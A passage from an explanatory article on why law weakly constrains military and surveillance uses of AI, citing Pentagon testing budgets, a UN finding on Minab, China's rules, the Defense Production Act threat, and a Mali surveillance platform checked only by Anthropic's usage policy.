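Enforcement also costs money. The Senate committee wants the Pentagon's operational testing office to ensure that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. Liang notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office by two-thirds. Congress could pass the committee's rules and still leave the office with too few people to carry them out.

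Some governments ignore clear rules. The laws of war already required armies to do everything feasible to verify their targets before any army used a language model. The UN mission found that the United States had failed to do this at Minab, but the mission had no power to punish anyone. A new rule on AI would have the same problem unless a court or prosecutor was willing to enforce it.

Many states do not intend to bind themselves by law. China's AI rules require companies to suppress political content, so the law there is a tool of surveillance. A democratic government can also use the law to override a company's limits, as Hegseth threatened to do with the Defense Production Act.

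The law therefore offers the least protection to people like those in Mali whose phones the intelligence service can monitor. Mali's requirement for court orders did not stop the platform, and neither the EU's AI Act nor the Fourth Amendment protects these people. The only rule known to have been enforced against the consultant who designed the platform was Anthropic's usage policy, and it was enforced too late to stop it.
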